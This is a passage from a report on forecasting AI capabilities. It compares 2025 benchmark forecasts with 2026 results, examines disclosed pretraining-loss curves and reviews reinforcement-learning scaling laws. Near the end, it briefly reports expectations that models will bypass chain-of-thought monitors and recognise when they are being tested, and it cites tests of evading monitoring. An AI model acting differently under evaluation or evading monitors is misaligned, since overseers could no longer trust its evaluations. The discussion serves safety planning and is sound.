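Elsewhere in the paper, the two SWE-bench figures are 55% and 85%. The researchers give intervals for the dates but not for the January scores. They calculated the intervals by repeating the fit on 10,000 random resamples of the data. These intervals account for the uncertainty from having few models, but not for the possibility that developers would start training models differently.

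The forecasters knew that such a change might be under way. Most of their data came from models that had improved through more pretraining, but OpenAI's o1 had recently shown the value of training a model to reason at length before answering. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that some of the forecasters thought the estimates were too conservative for this reason.

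The Cybench forecast also extrapolated far beyond its data. No model had solved more than 20% of Cybench with the simple scaffold, so the forecast of 55% depended on the shape of the S-curve well above any score in the low-elicitation fit. The RE-Bench data covered eight models, all tested by METR, and the highest score was 0.51.

### The results

By the end of January 2026, models had beaten four of the five forecasts. Errors here are the forecast minus the result, so a negative error means the forecast was too low.

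| Test | Elicitation | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 76.8% | −22.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 points |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | 82% | −27 points |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 82% | −16 points |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.40 |

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, achieved the 80.9% score (Kanchwala, 2025, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*). It was still the best score in late February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The fairest comparison for the low-elicitation forecast is a run by the benchmark's own team, which tested current models with the same minimal scaffold and the same instructions. Opus 4.5 again came first, with 76.8% (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

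The Cybench result comes from the same model's system card. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 challenges and reports an average success rate of 82% on a single attempt. If the omitted challenge counted as a failure, the score would be 80%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a RE-Bench score of 1.13 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Because two problems are missing, this comparison is the least exact of the three.

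The forecast dates show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the high-elicitation forecast of 90% in March 2026 was almost exactly right, since Inside Job's April leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. The low-elicitation forecast of January 2028 was much too late. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with only a minimal scaffold by September 2026, at least 16 months earlier.

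A model probably reached 90% on Cybench in February 2026, before the forecast's 95% interval began. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's later cyber tests, reports a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6 on a subset of 35 challenges. This is uncertain because a model that solved those 35 and failed the other five would score 87.5%. The RE-Bench result came a year ahead of the central forecast but inside its interval, which was almost eight years wide and so excluded very little.

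### Separating the trend from elicitation

On SWE-bench Verified, the low forecast was far too low and the high one somewhat too high. The researchers had expected simple and elaborate scaffolds to be 33 points apart in January 2026, but for Opus 4.5 the difference was 4 points. The gap also shrank in log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), from 1.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.25 for Opus 4.5. Using log-odds removes most of the narrowing that is inevitable as scores approach 100%. Newer models seem to do much of what older scaffolds did for them, such as planning, checking and retrying.

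The models therefore improved faster than the low forecast assumed. The best score with the simple scaffold in the original data was o1's 34%. Reaching 54% required the log-odds to rise by about 0.8, and they rose by about 1.85. Part of that rise may reflect elicitation, because the February 2026 run let models reason at length and used a different scaffold. The notes to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* record that scores rose significantly when the group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that scores on that harder successor test differed between two scaffolds by 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 points for GPT-5. Isolating the trend would require running the original scaffold, whose code is public, on the models of early 2026.

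Flaws in the benchmark may explain most of the overestimate in the high forecast. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 84%, but the forecasters' S-curve assumed a ceiling of 100%. However, Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were faulty, and doubted that flaws explained why scores had stopped near 80%. Later models scored well above 84%, but this does not necessarily reflect skill, because OpenAI found that the leading models it checked could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory.

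Elicitation explains less of the error on Cybench. The result was 16 points above even the high forecast and came from single attempts in an environment with standard hacking tools. Repeated attempts would have raised the score further. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of the challenges on a single attempt. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that it solved 76.5% of a slightly different set when allowed ten attempts.

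Two other causes are more likely. One is that the best score rises in jumps when companies release models, while the forecast is a smooth curve. Extending the high forecast back to October 2025 gives roughly 56%, close to the 60% that Sonnet 4.5 had just scored. Opus 4.5 then added 22 points in a single release.

The other is that developers had begun to train for the skill. Anthropic assigned a small research team to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, although it says it avoided work that clearly favoured attackers. This training would hardly affect Chatbot Arena ratings, which depend on how much people like a model's answers. Ratings were already a poor guide to agent performance in the forecasters' own data. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar ratings (1274, 1285 and 1284), but they scored 5%, 12.5% and 20% on Cybench and 8%, 21% and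 33% on SWE-bench Verified, so even a perfect forecast of their ratings would have left most of that variation unexplained.

### How human forecasters did

People who made forecasts at about the same time had a record similar to the statistical model's, except on RE-Bench, where they were much more accurate. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the median forecasts of the 421 participants were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. The first two were close to the statistical model's high-elicitation forecasts and were wrong in the same directions. On RE-Bench, the participants came within 0.03 of the result, while the statistical model missed by 0.40. They had an advantage there, because the survey gave them a current best score of about 0.6, while the statistical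 model had no score above 0.51. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was somewhat more accurate on Cybench, with a forecast of 70.3%, though only eight people answered that question.

Respondents' written reasons show why their Cybench forecasts were wrong. Many thought the challenges looked hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, they expected companies to work hard to raise their scores because companies liked to advertise them.

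About 130 respondents also gave ranges for Cybench that they were 80% sure would contain the actual score, and 70% of those ranges did. For SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 87% did. This is good calibration for a group of volunteers, and it shows that many respondents whose Cybench forecasts missed had allowed for a higher score.

The same survey asked about OpenAI's capability thresholds, which at the time rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. Respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, both from low to medium, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI thinks respondents misjudged the weapons question mainly because they underestimated how much models could help people with only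 basic training in biology. Three outcomes are too few to measure accuracy, but the most surprising one was for the weapons threshold, which depends on how much a model helps people, and none of the survey's benchmarks measured that.

Two later reviews seem to disagree about whether forecasters expected too much or too little. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which they had published with colleagues in April 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Progress was among the slowest on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and the actual figure was 74.5%. By contrast, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that experts, the public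 and professional-level forecasters had nearly all underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 Todd had predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The reviews mostly agree about the facts but compare them with different expectations. *AI 2027* described an unusually fast path to superhuman AI, so progress at three-quarters of its pace was still faster than most people had predicted. Todd estimates that progress ran at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded only predictions about 2025, while Todd could include most of 2026, when mathematics scores rose very quickly. The choice of tests matters too. When the scenario appeared, SWE-bench Verified scores were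 already above 70%, with little room to improve and many faulty problems in the test, while FrontierMath scores were still low and had more room to rise.

Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. Progress had accelerated in 2024, and Todd assumed it would slow partway back to the older trend. Todd also underrated small gains at low scores. Going from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of success. These small gains fall in the flat tail of the S-curve, which misleads people who judge by eye as well as those who fit formulas.

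Even skilled forecasters erred in different directions on different tests. Three employees of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 in the survey. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did especially well on Cybench, where most people's forecasts were too low. One did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, and in each case their forecasts were too high. A company therefore couldn't correct such forecasts by raising or lowering all of them.

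### Using such a forecast inside a company

A forecast of the best score at a given date depends only on the date, not on any particular training run. The prediction is the same whether the company plans to use ten times its previous compute or none at all. On the low-elicitation curve for Cybench, postponing a model's release from January to July 2026 would raise its predicted score from 55% to about 71%, even though the model would be unchanged.

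In the backtest, release date was a poor predictor of an individual model's scores. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, not just those on the frontier, it was the worst of their four predictors, with a typical error of 14.6 points. Compute had an error of 10.2, Chatbot Arena ratings 8.0 and the principal component 6.8. Release date works better for the frontier because the best of many models improves fairly steadily even when individual companies succeed or fail. A company that usually trails the leader would therefore overestimate its next model's scores if it used the frontier forecast, and a company about to take the lead might underestimate them.

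The forecast is more useful for planning around other developers. If a company expects some competitor's model to solve two-thirds of Cybench by January, it can schedule its defences accordingly, whatever it decides to train. The forecast is also a baseline for internal predictions. If small runs suggest a score well above the public trend for the planned release date, the company's leaders have a reason to ask why. But the trend depends on companies' decisions about which models to train, so if the leading company cancels its run, the best score at that date may be lower than forecast.

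The errors were large enough to affect a decision. Suppose a company had decided in February 2025 to prepare stronger safeguards before training any model likely to exceed 75% on Cybench. Based on either forecast, it would have expected scores to still be some way below that limit in January 2026, but Opus 4.5 passed it in November 2025. No such limit applied to that model, because Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. In the system card, Anthropic describes the improvement in the model's cyber results as within expectation, given its general progress in coding and long tasks, but the cyber section gives no expected scores.

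A developer could use its planned compute instead of the date. In the backtest, forecasts from compute through the principal component had a typical error of 10.5 points, somewhat worse than forecasts from dates. Pimpale and colleagues had to treat compute from different developers and years as equivalent, and they warn that forecasts from compute within one model family miss later improvements in algorithms. A developer can measure those improvements in its own small runs, and it has compute and loss figures for its earlier models that outsiders lack.

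## Pretraining loss and capability at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

Until late 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic could compare the pretraining loss of their large models with the models' capabilities. On 22 November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) disclosed the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve on 4 December. Anyone can now check whether a company could have predicted a model's capabilities from its loss.

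### What the companies measured

Pachocki thinks of a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can be used to store it in fewer bits. In this view, most other techniques only make use of the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict. According to Pachocki, OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019 and has measured it on held-out internal code since GPT-3.5. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them joking that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

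On this code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 assigned it 47%.

The Chinese-language report 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the values in Kaplan's charts, along with each model's score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For OpenAI's models they are:

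| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Anthropic's loss figures are much lower than OpenAI's, running from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the lower figures don't mean that Anthropic's models are better, and Kaplan considers only the slopes of the two curves comparable.

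The companies also cut text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its average loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes this difference, but the companies would still need to test their models on the same text.

### The acceleration in 2026

Cotra and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This factor is uncertain because the second line covers less than a year. 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

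The contrast is so large partly because OpenAI's loss had hardly moved before. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. OpenAI was making progress in other ways in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the company had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A return to pretraining after that would make loss fall suddenly, even if pretraining methods had been improving steadily all along.

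The decline in Anthropic's pretraining loss sped up much less than OpenAI's. Its reported loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year between Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Anthropic's best internal model in November, a little more than double the early rate. These rates come from only a few models, but they suggest that the sevenfold acceleration is specific to OpenAI.

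Better methods probably explain much of the recent fall in loss. Kaplan writes that algorithms have improved so quickly that a model's loss now indicates its ability far better than its training compute does. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic cofounder, says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. A curve fitted to last year's runs will therefore predict too high a loss for this year's, so the company has to repeat its small runs with the new methods. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

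Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary of GPT-4's, so it cuts the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token even if the total loss is unchanged. If it needed 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would appear to have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If it didn't, its models improved more before 2026 than the graph shows, and the acceleration is less than sevenfold. The tokenizer change can't explain the steep fall in 2026.

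Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's test without making them better at other things. This is a reasonable worry, because Lourie and colleagues had found that small models can rank differently on code and on web text. Ivanov tested it on open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Their losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, and the choice of text hardly changed how loss related to capability. This weakens the objection but can't rule it out for OpenAI, whose training data may have changed differently.

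OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small, but random variation is unlikely to explain the drop in loss from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. That drop was 0.115, which is larger than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. The difference comes from post-training, mainly reinforcement learning that taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. Ranking the four models by loss alone would put GPT-4.5 first, but it is third by index score.

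Anthropic's data show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to a large difference in test scores. AECI seems to use about the same scale as the public ECI, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both. On a benchmark where a model with GPT-4o's index would score 20%, the ECI's S-curves imply that a model with o3's index would score about 59% if the slope is gentle, like WeirdML's, and about 96% if it is steep, like ARC-AGI's. A company that relied on pretraining loss would have expected 20% from both models.

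The two measures also accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score increased by about 90% from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. When its loss began to fall quickly in 2026, ECI growth didn't speed up to the same extent, according to METR's analysis. A forecaster who had assumed that a given drop in loss always brings the same gain in capability would have expected too little progress in 2024 and 2025 and too much in 2026.

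These examples are consistent with the earlier finding that models with equal loss perform equally well on downstream tasks. That finding came from experiments in which the researchers controlled the training recipe. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their post-training from one model to the next, as companies planning a new frontier model normally do.

### Where loss did track capability

Among Anthropic's models from June to November 2026, the relation is much closer.

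| Claude model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A simple calculation shows how useful loss would have been here. A straight line through the four released models is

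AECI = 335.2 − 654·L

For the internal models, it gives 179.6, 184.1 and 188.1, which are too high by 3.8, 2.3 and 1.8 points respectively. Release dates are a poor guide to internal models, because a company may have a model for some time before releasing it. Loss has the advantage of describing the particular model.

This test is generous because it uses each internal model's measured loss and extends the line only from 0.237 to 0.225. The line also fits older models badly, giving the three Sonnets an index of about 153, which is 12 to 23 points too high. Anthropic's post-training improved a great deal between early 2025 and mid-2026, and a line fitted to the later models includes that improvement. Loss can therefore give a good estimate of the next model's general capability while post-training stays much the same, but when post-training changes, forecasters also have to predict how much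 the line will change.

### How fast the relation changes

Ivanov estimated the size of this drift using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. The study measured the loss of each model's pretrained version on text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, in a form that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. It then fitted one formula to all the models:

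ECI = a − b·L + 6.9·t

Here t is the release date in years, and a and b are constants. The last term means that, at the same pretraining loss, models released a year later scored 6.9 ECI points higher, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the scores of the best open-weight models rose 13.3 points a year. Capability at a fixed loss therefore rose about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

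A company that predicted its new model's loss perfectly, but used a relation between loss and capability that was accurate a year earlier, would still forecast the index about 7 points too low. On a benchmark where the old relation predicted a score of 50%, the model would score about 63% if the slope was gentle and 81% if it was steep.

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI among the 19 models. The models range widely in size, so much of that variation is between small and large models, and the figure is weak evidence of how well the formula would predict the next large one. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to closed frontier models. All 19 were reasoning models, so the study leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss and came out about a year apart. That gain is roughly three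 times Ivanov's annual rate. The past rate may be a poor guide whenever a company finds a new way to train models after pretraining.

### Which abilities appear at which loss

A company that could perfectly predict general capability still wouldn't know which new abilities to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, responded to OpenAI's graph by writing that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis" (quoted by Mowshowitz). OpenAI labeled a loss of about 0.76 as the point where major mathematical results began, but only after the model existed.

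OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 is a partial answer to Yudkowsky, because it predicted performance on specific programming problems in advance. However, small models could already solve those problems occasionally, so OpenAI had successes to extrapolate from. Forecasters couldn't do the same for groundbreaking mathematical proofs, because no smaller model was producing any.

The label may not apply to the next model that reaches a loss of 0.76, because the model that produced the results had also gone through the post-training of 2026. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows how much post-training can add at a given loss. A model with the same loss and weaker post-training might not have produced the same results, and one with better post-training might have produced them at a higher loss.

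Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim, Pachocki admits to not knowing what these will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". This is too vague to check as a forecast of evaluation results, because it doesn't specify a test or a score and it would be hard to say afterwards that no transformative capability had appeared.

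The date when loss might reach this range is easier to estimate. OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732 in November 2026. At the rate Cotra and colleagues found for 2026, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, both in early 2027. At the pre-2026 rate, it would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half and 0.68 in almost two and a half years. Pachocki thinks another avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

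Pachocki does specifically predict that the usual ways of checking a model's behaviour will become less reliable. Many of these rely on reading the model's chain of thought. Writing out reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss, so loss reflects what the model can do without it. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor that reads the reasoning with less information. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognizing when they are being tested, which would make evaluation results harder to trust.

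How much improvement a given fall in loss represents also depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. If the floor is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the reducible loss and, with the exponent of 0.1 from the invented example, takes about 14 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.65, the same step removes 55% and takes about 2,700 times as much compute.

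### Loss as an early signal

Loss is still the earliest direct measurement of a large model. A company can track it throughout pretraining and has the final figure before reinforcement learning begins, when many of the abilities that evaluators test for have yet to develop. A company can also predict the loss before the run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Loss summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number. Benchmarks stop being useful once models score near 100%, but loss can keep falling until it approaches its floor, whose value is unknown. Loss might also reveal an unusually large gain in ability that no existing test covers, but it wouldn't show what the new ability was.

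The published curves consist of measurements, so they can't show how accurately either company predicts loss in advance. The measured loss comes after the company has paid for pretraining, so it can't inform the decision to start training, but it could inform decisions about post-training. If the loss were much lower than expected, the company could delay reinforcement learning, prepare more demanding evaluations or improve its security.

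To use loss as a warning, the company would choose a level in advance and prepare before any model crossed it. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they have reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit on it could push them toward more dangerous methods.

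OpenAI's models show the first of these problems. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which has an index of 137, but allowed o3, which has an index of 149. From the open-weight results, Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the same relation held for frontier models. Larsen and colleagues think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a company's models could cross the most serious capability thresholds while their loss stayed above the limit.

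Gaming the loss measurement is mostly a problem for shared limits. A company that uses loss only for its own forecasts has no reason to falsify it, but under a limit it would benefit from making its model look worse than it is. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to some of the text, yet it could still be very capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but according to 机器之心, Kaplan gives subtler examples, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining or training partly on an objective other than predicting the next token. Either can raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Developers have less incentive to make a model look worse on a capability index, because they would have to either make a worse product or misreport its results.

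Such changes also matter to an honest forecaster. If a company adopts a new objective because it works better, its next model's loss will no longer be comparable with the earlier ones. Larsen and colleagues point out that auditors might find it hard to say whether such a change counted as gaming. They think an independent group could fairly easily build a shared dataset for measuring every company's models. The group would have to keep the text private, since a model trained on it would have a misleadingly low loss.

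Kaplan worries that a limit would push developers toward a dangerous method, applying much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic post-trained four Claude models of different sizes together and scored their misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower scores are better. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. With similar post-training, then, the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a general capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is accelerating AI research.

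## Predicting what post-training will add

Dangerous-capability evaluations test post-trained models, often running as agents with tools. A forecast of the pretrained model therefore leaves out the effect of post-training, which can be large. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, for example, had almost equal loss but very different scores. To predict this effect, researchers have extrapolated the progress of reinforcement learning, fine-tuned small models to bring out an ability early, and tested models before training was complete.

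### Curves for reinforcement learning

Companies have increased their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on it for o3 as for o1, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) finding out whether the results of such training follow a predictable curve. The one they settled on is S-shaped:

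R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R_0 is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited training of this kind. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B, the efficiency parameter, sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

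A training recipe can have a higher ceiling but a later midpoint. When the model could write about 14,000 tokens per problem, the fitted ceiling was 0.610 and the midpoint came at about 2,500 GPU-hours. With 32,000 tokens, the ceiling rose to 0.645 but the midpoint moved to about 11,300 GPU-hours, so the better recipe looked worse for a long time. Small technical choices also affected the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Because the ceiling depends on the recipe as well as the pretrained model, a company can't assume that last year's ceiling still applies.

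The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000, leaving out the unstable first 1,500, and got a ceiling of 0.645. A fit to the whole run gave 0.655, a difference within their error margin of 0.02, which they based on three repeats of a smaller run. They also extrapolated a run of a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000, and the later results again lay close to the curve. The two extrapolations therefore covered 2-fold and 2.8-fold increases in reinforcement-learning compute. The S-shape mattered because a power law fitted to the same half of the large run predicted a ceiling of 1.0.

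These forecasts were easier than they sound because the curves predicted little further improvement. By the published parameters, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. That left a predicted rise of at most about 3 percentage points, so a forecast of no further progress would also have come close. For Scout, the predicted rise was at most about 6 points. Estimating the ceiling is much harder while the score is still climbing. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, warn that nobody can identify it reliably until a run is long enough to level off.

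The score in these curves came from 1,000 mathematics problems that the researchers held out of the training set, so the test closely resembled the training. Scores on the AIME competition rose similarly. But when the model trained on small batches of problems, its scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while its score on the held-out problems kept rising. A dangerous-capability evaluation is more like an outside benchmark, unless the company trains its model on similar tasks.

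Later work confirms that the curves are less dependable away from the training task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. When the researchers fitted curves to early training to predict the rest, their predictions varied in accuracy with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

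Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning most often raised a model's success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, both figures rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. A company that relies on a forecast of single-attempt scores could therefore misjudge what an attacker who can make a thousand attempts could do.

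One reason for the irregularity is that a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so its training data change as it improves, whereas the text used in pretraining stays the same whatever the model does. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, argues that not every training environment has a scaling law.

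### From pretraining loss to the result of reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues' curve starts from one pretrained model, so a company can't fit it until that model exists. Shen and colleagues tried to connect pretraining and post-training using chess, where a model small enough to train many times can still play reasonably well and a computer can check every move.

They built models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and put them through a miniature version of the usual process. The models first learned to predict the moves in human games, then learned from written-out lines of play to consider several continuations before moving. Finally, they practised puzzles by reinforcement learning and received a reward only if every move was right. The researchers ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Few of these runs lasted long enough to show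 a ceiling, so they used a straight line in place of the S-curve:

R(C) = R_ref + B·(log10 C − log10 C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds B to the score. B here is the slope of the line, not the exponent in the earlier formula. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. They also gained more from it, since B grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A forecaster who assumed that reinforcement learning adds the same number of points to every model would therefore underestimate the scores of better-pretrained models.

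An ordinary scaling law predicts the loss, so a forecaster can combine it with the relationship between loss and final score to estimate that score from the planned model size, the number of tokens and the amount of reinforcement learning. A company knows all three before a run. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they had pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

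The evidence comes from experiments that used far less compute than frontier training. Llama 3 405B used nearly 600,000 times as much pretraining compute as the largest budget in the chess sweep. The researchers also kept the post-training recipe fixed, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic changed theirs between models. They left the hardest puzzles out of the overall scores because their models hardly ever solved them, so the law has the familiar limitation that it doesn't cover tasks on which small models show no ability.

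### Fine-tuning to reveal an ability early

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* addresses that gap. Its starting point is that a model too weak to do a task when prompted with a few solved examples may be able to do it after fine-tuning on many. The researchers describe the score S on a task as flat until pretraining loss L falls to some level E, and rising in a straight line after that:

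S(L) = s_0 + a·max(E − L, 0)

Here s_0 is the score from guessing, a is the slope, and E is the point of emergence. Fine-tuning moves E to a higher loss, which a weaker model can reach, and more fine-tuning data moves it further. If D is the number of examples, then

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

with k, α and c fitted to the results. To predict when ordinary prompted models will begin to do the task, the forecaster extends this formula down to the handful of examples in a prompt.

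In an invented example, k is 0.05, α is 1 and c is 1.70, with natural logarithms, and the company's best model so far has a loss of 1.90. Models begin to succeed at a loss of 2.13 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, and at 2.01 after fine-tuning on 500. The company can observe both points. With five examples in a prompt, the formula gives a loss of 1.78, which none of the company's models has reached, so the company would predict that the ability will appear in prompted models soon after the present one.

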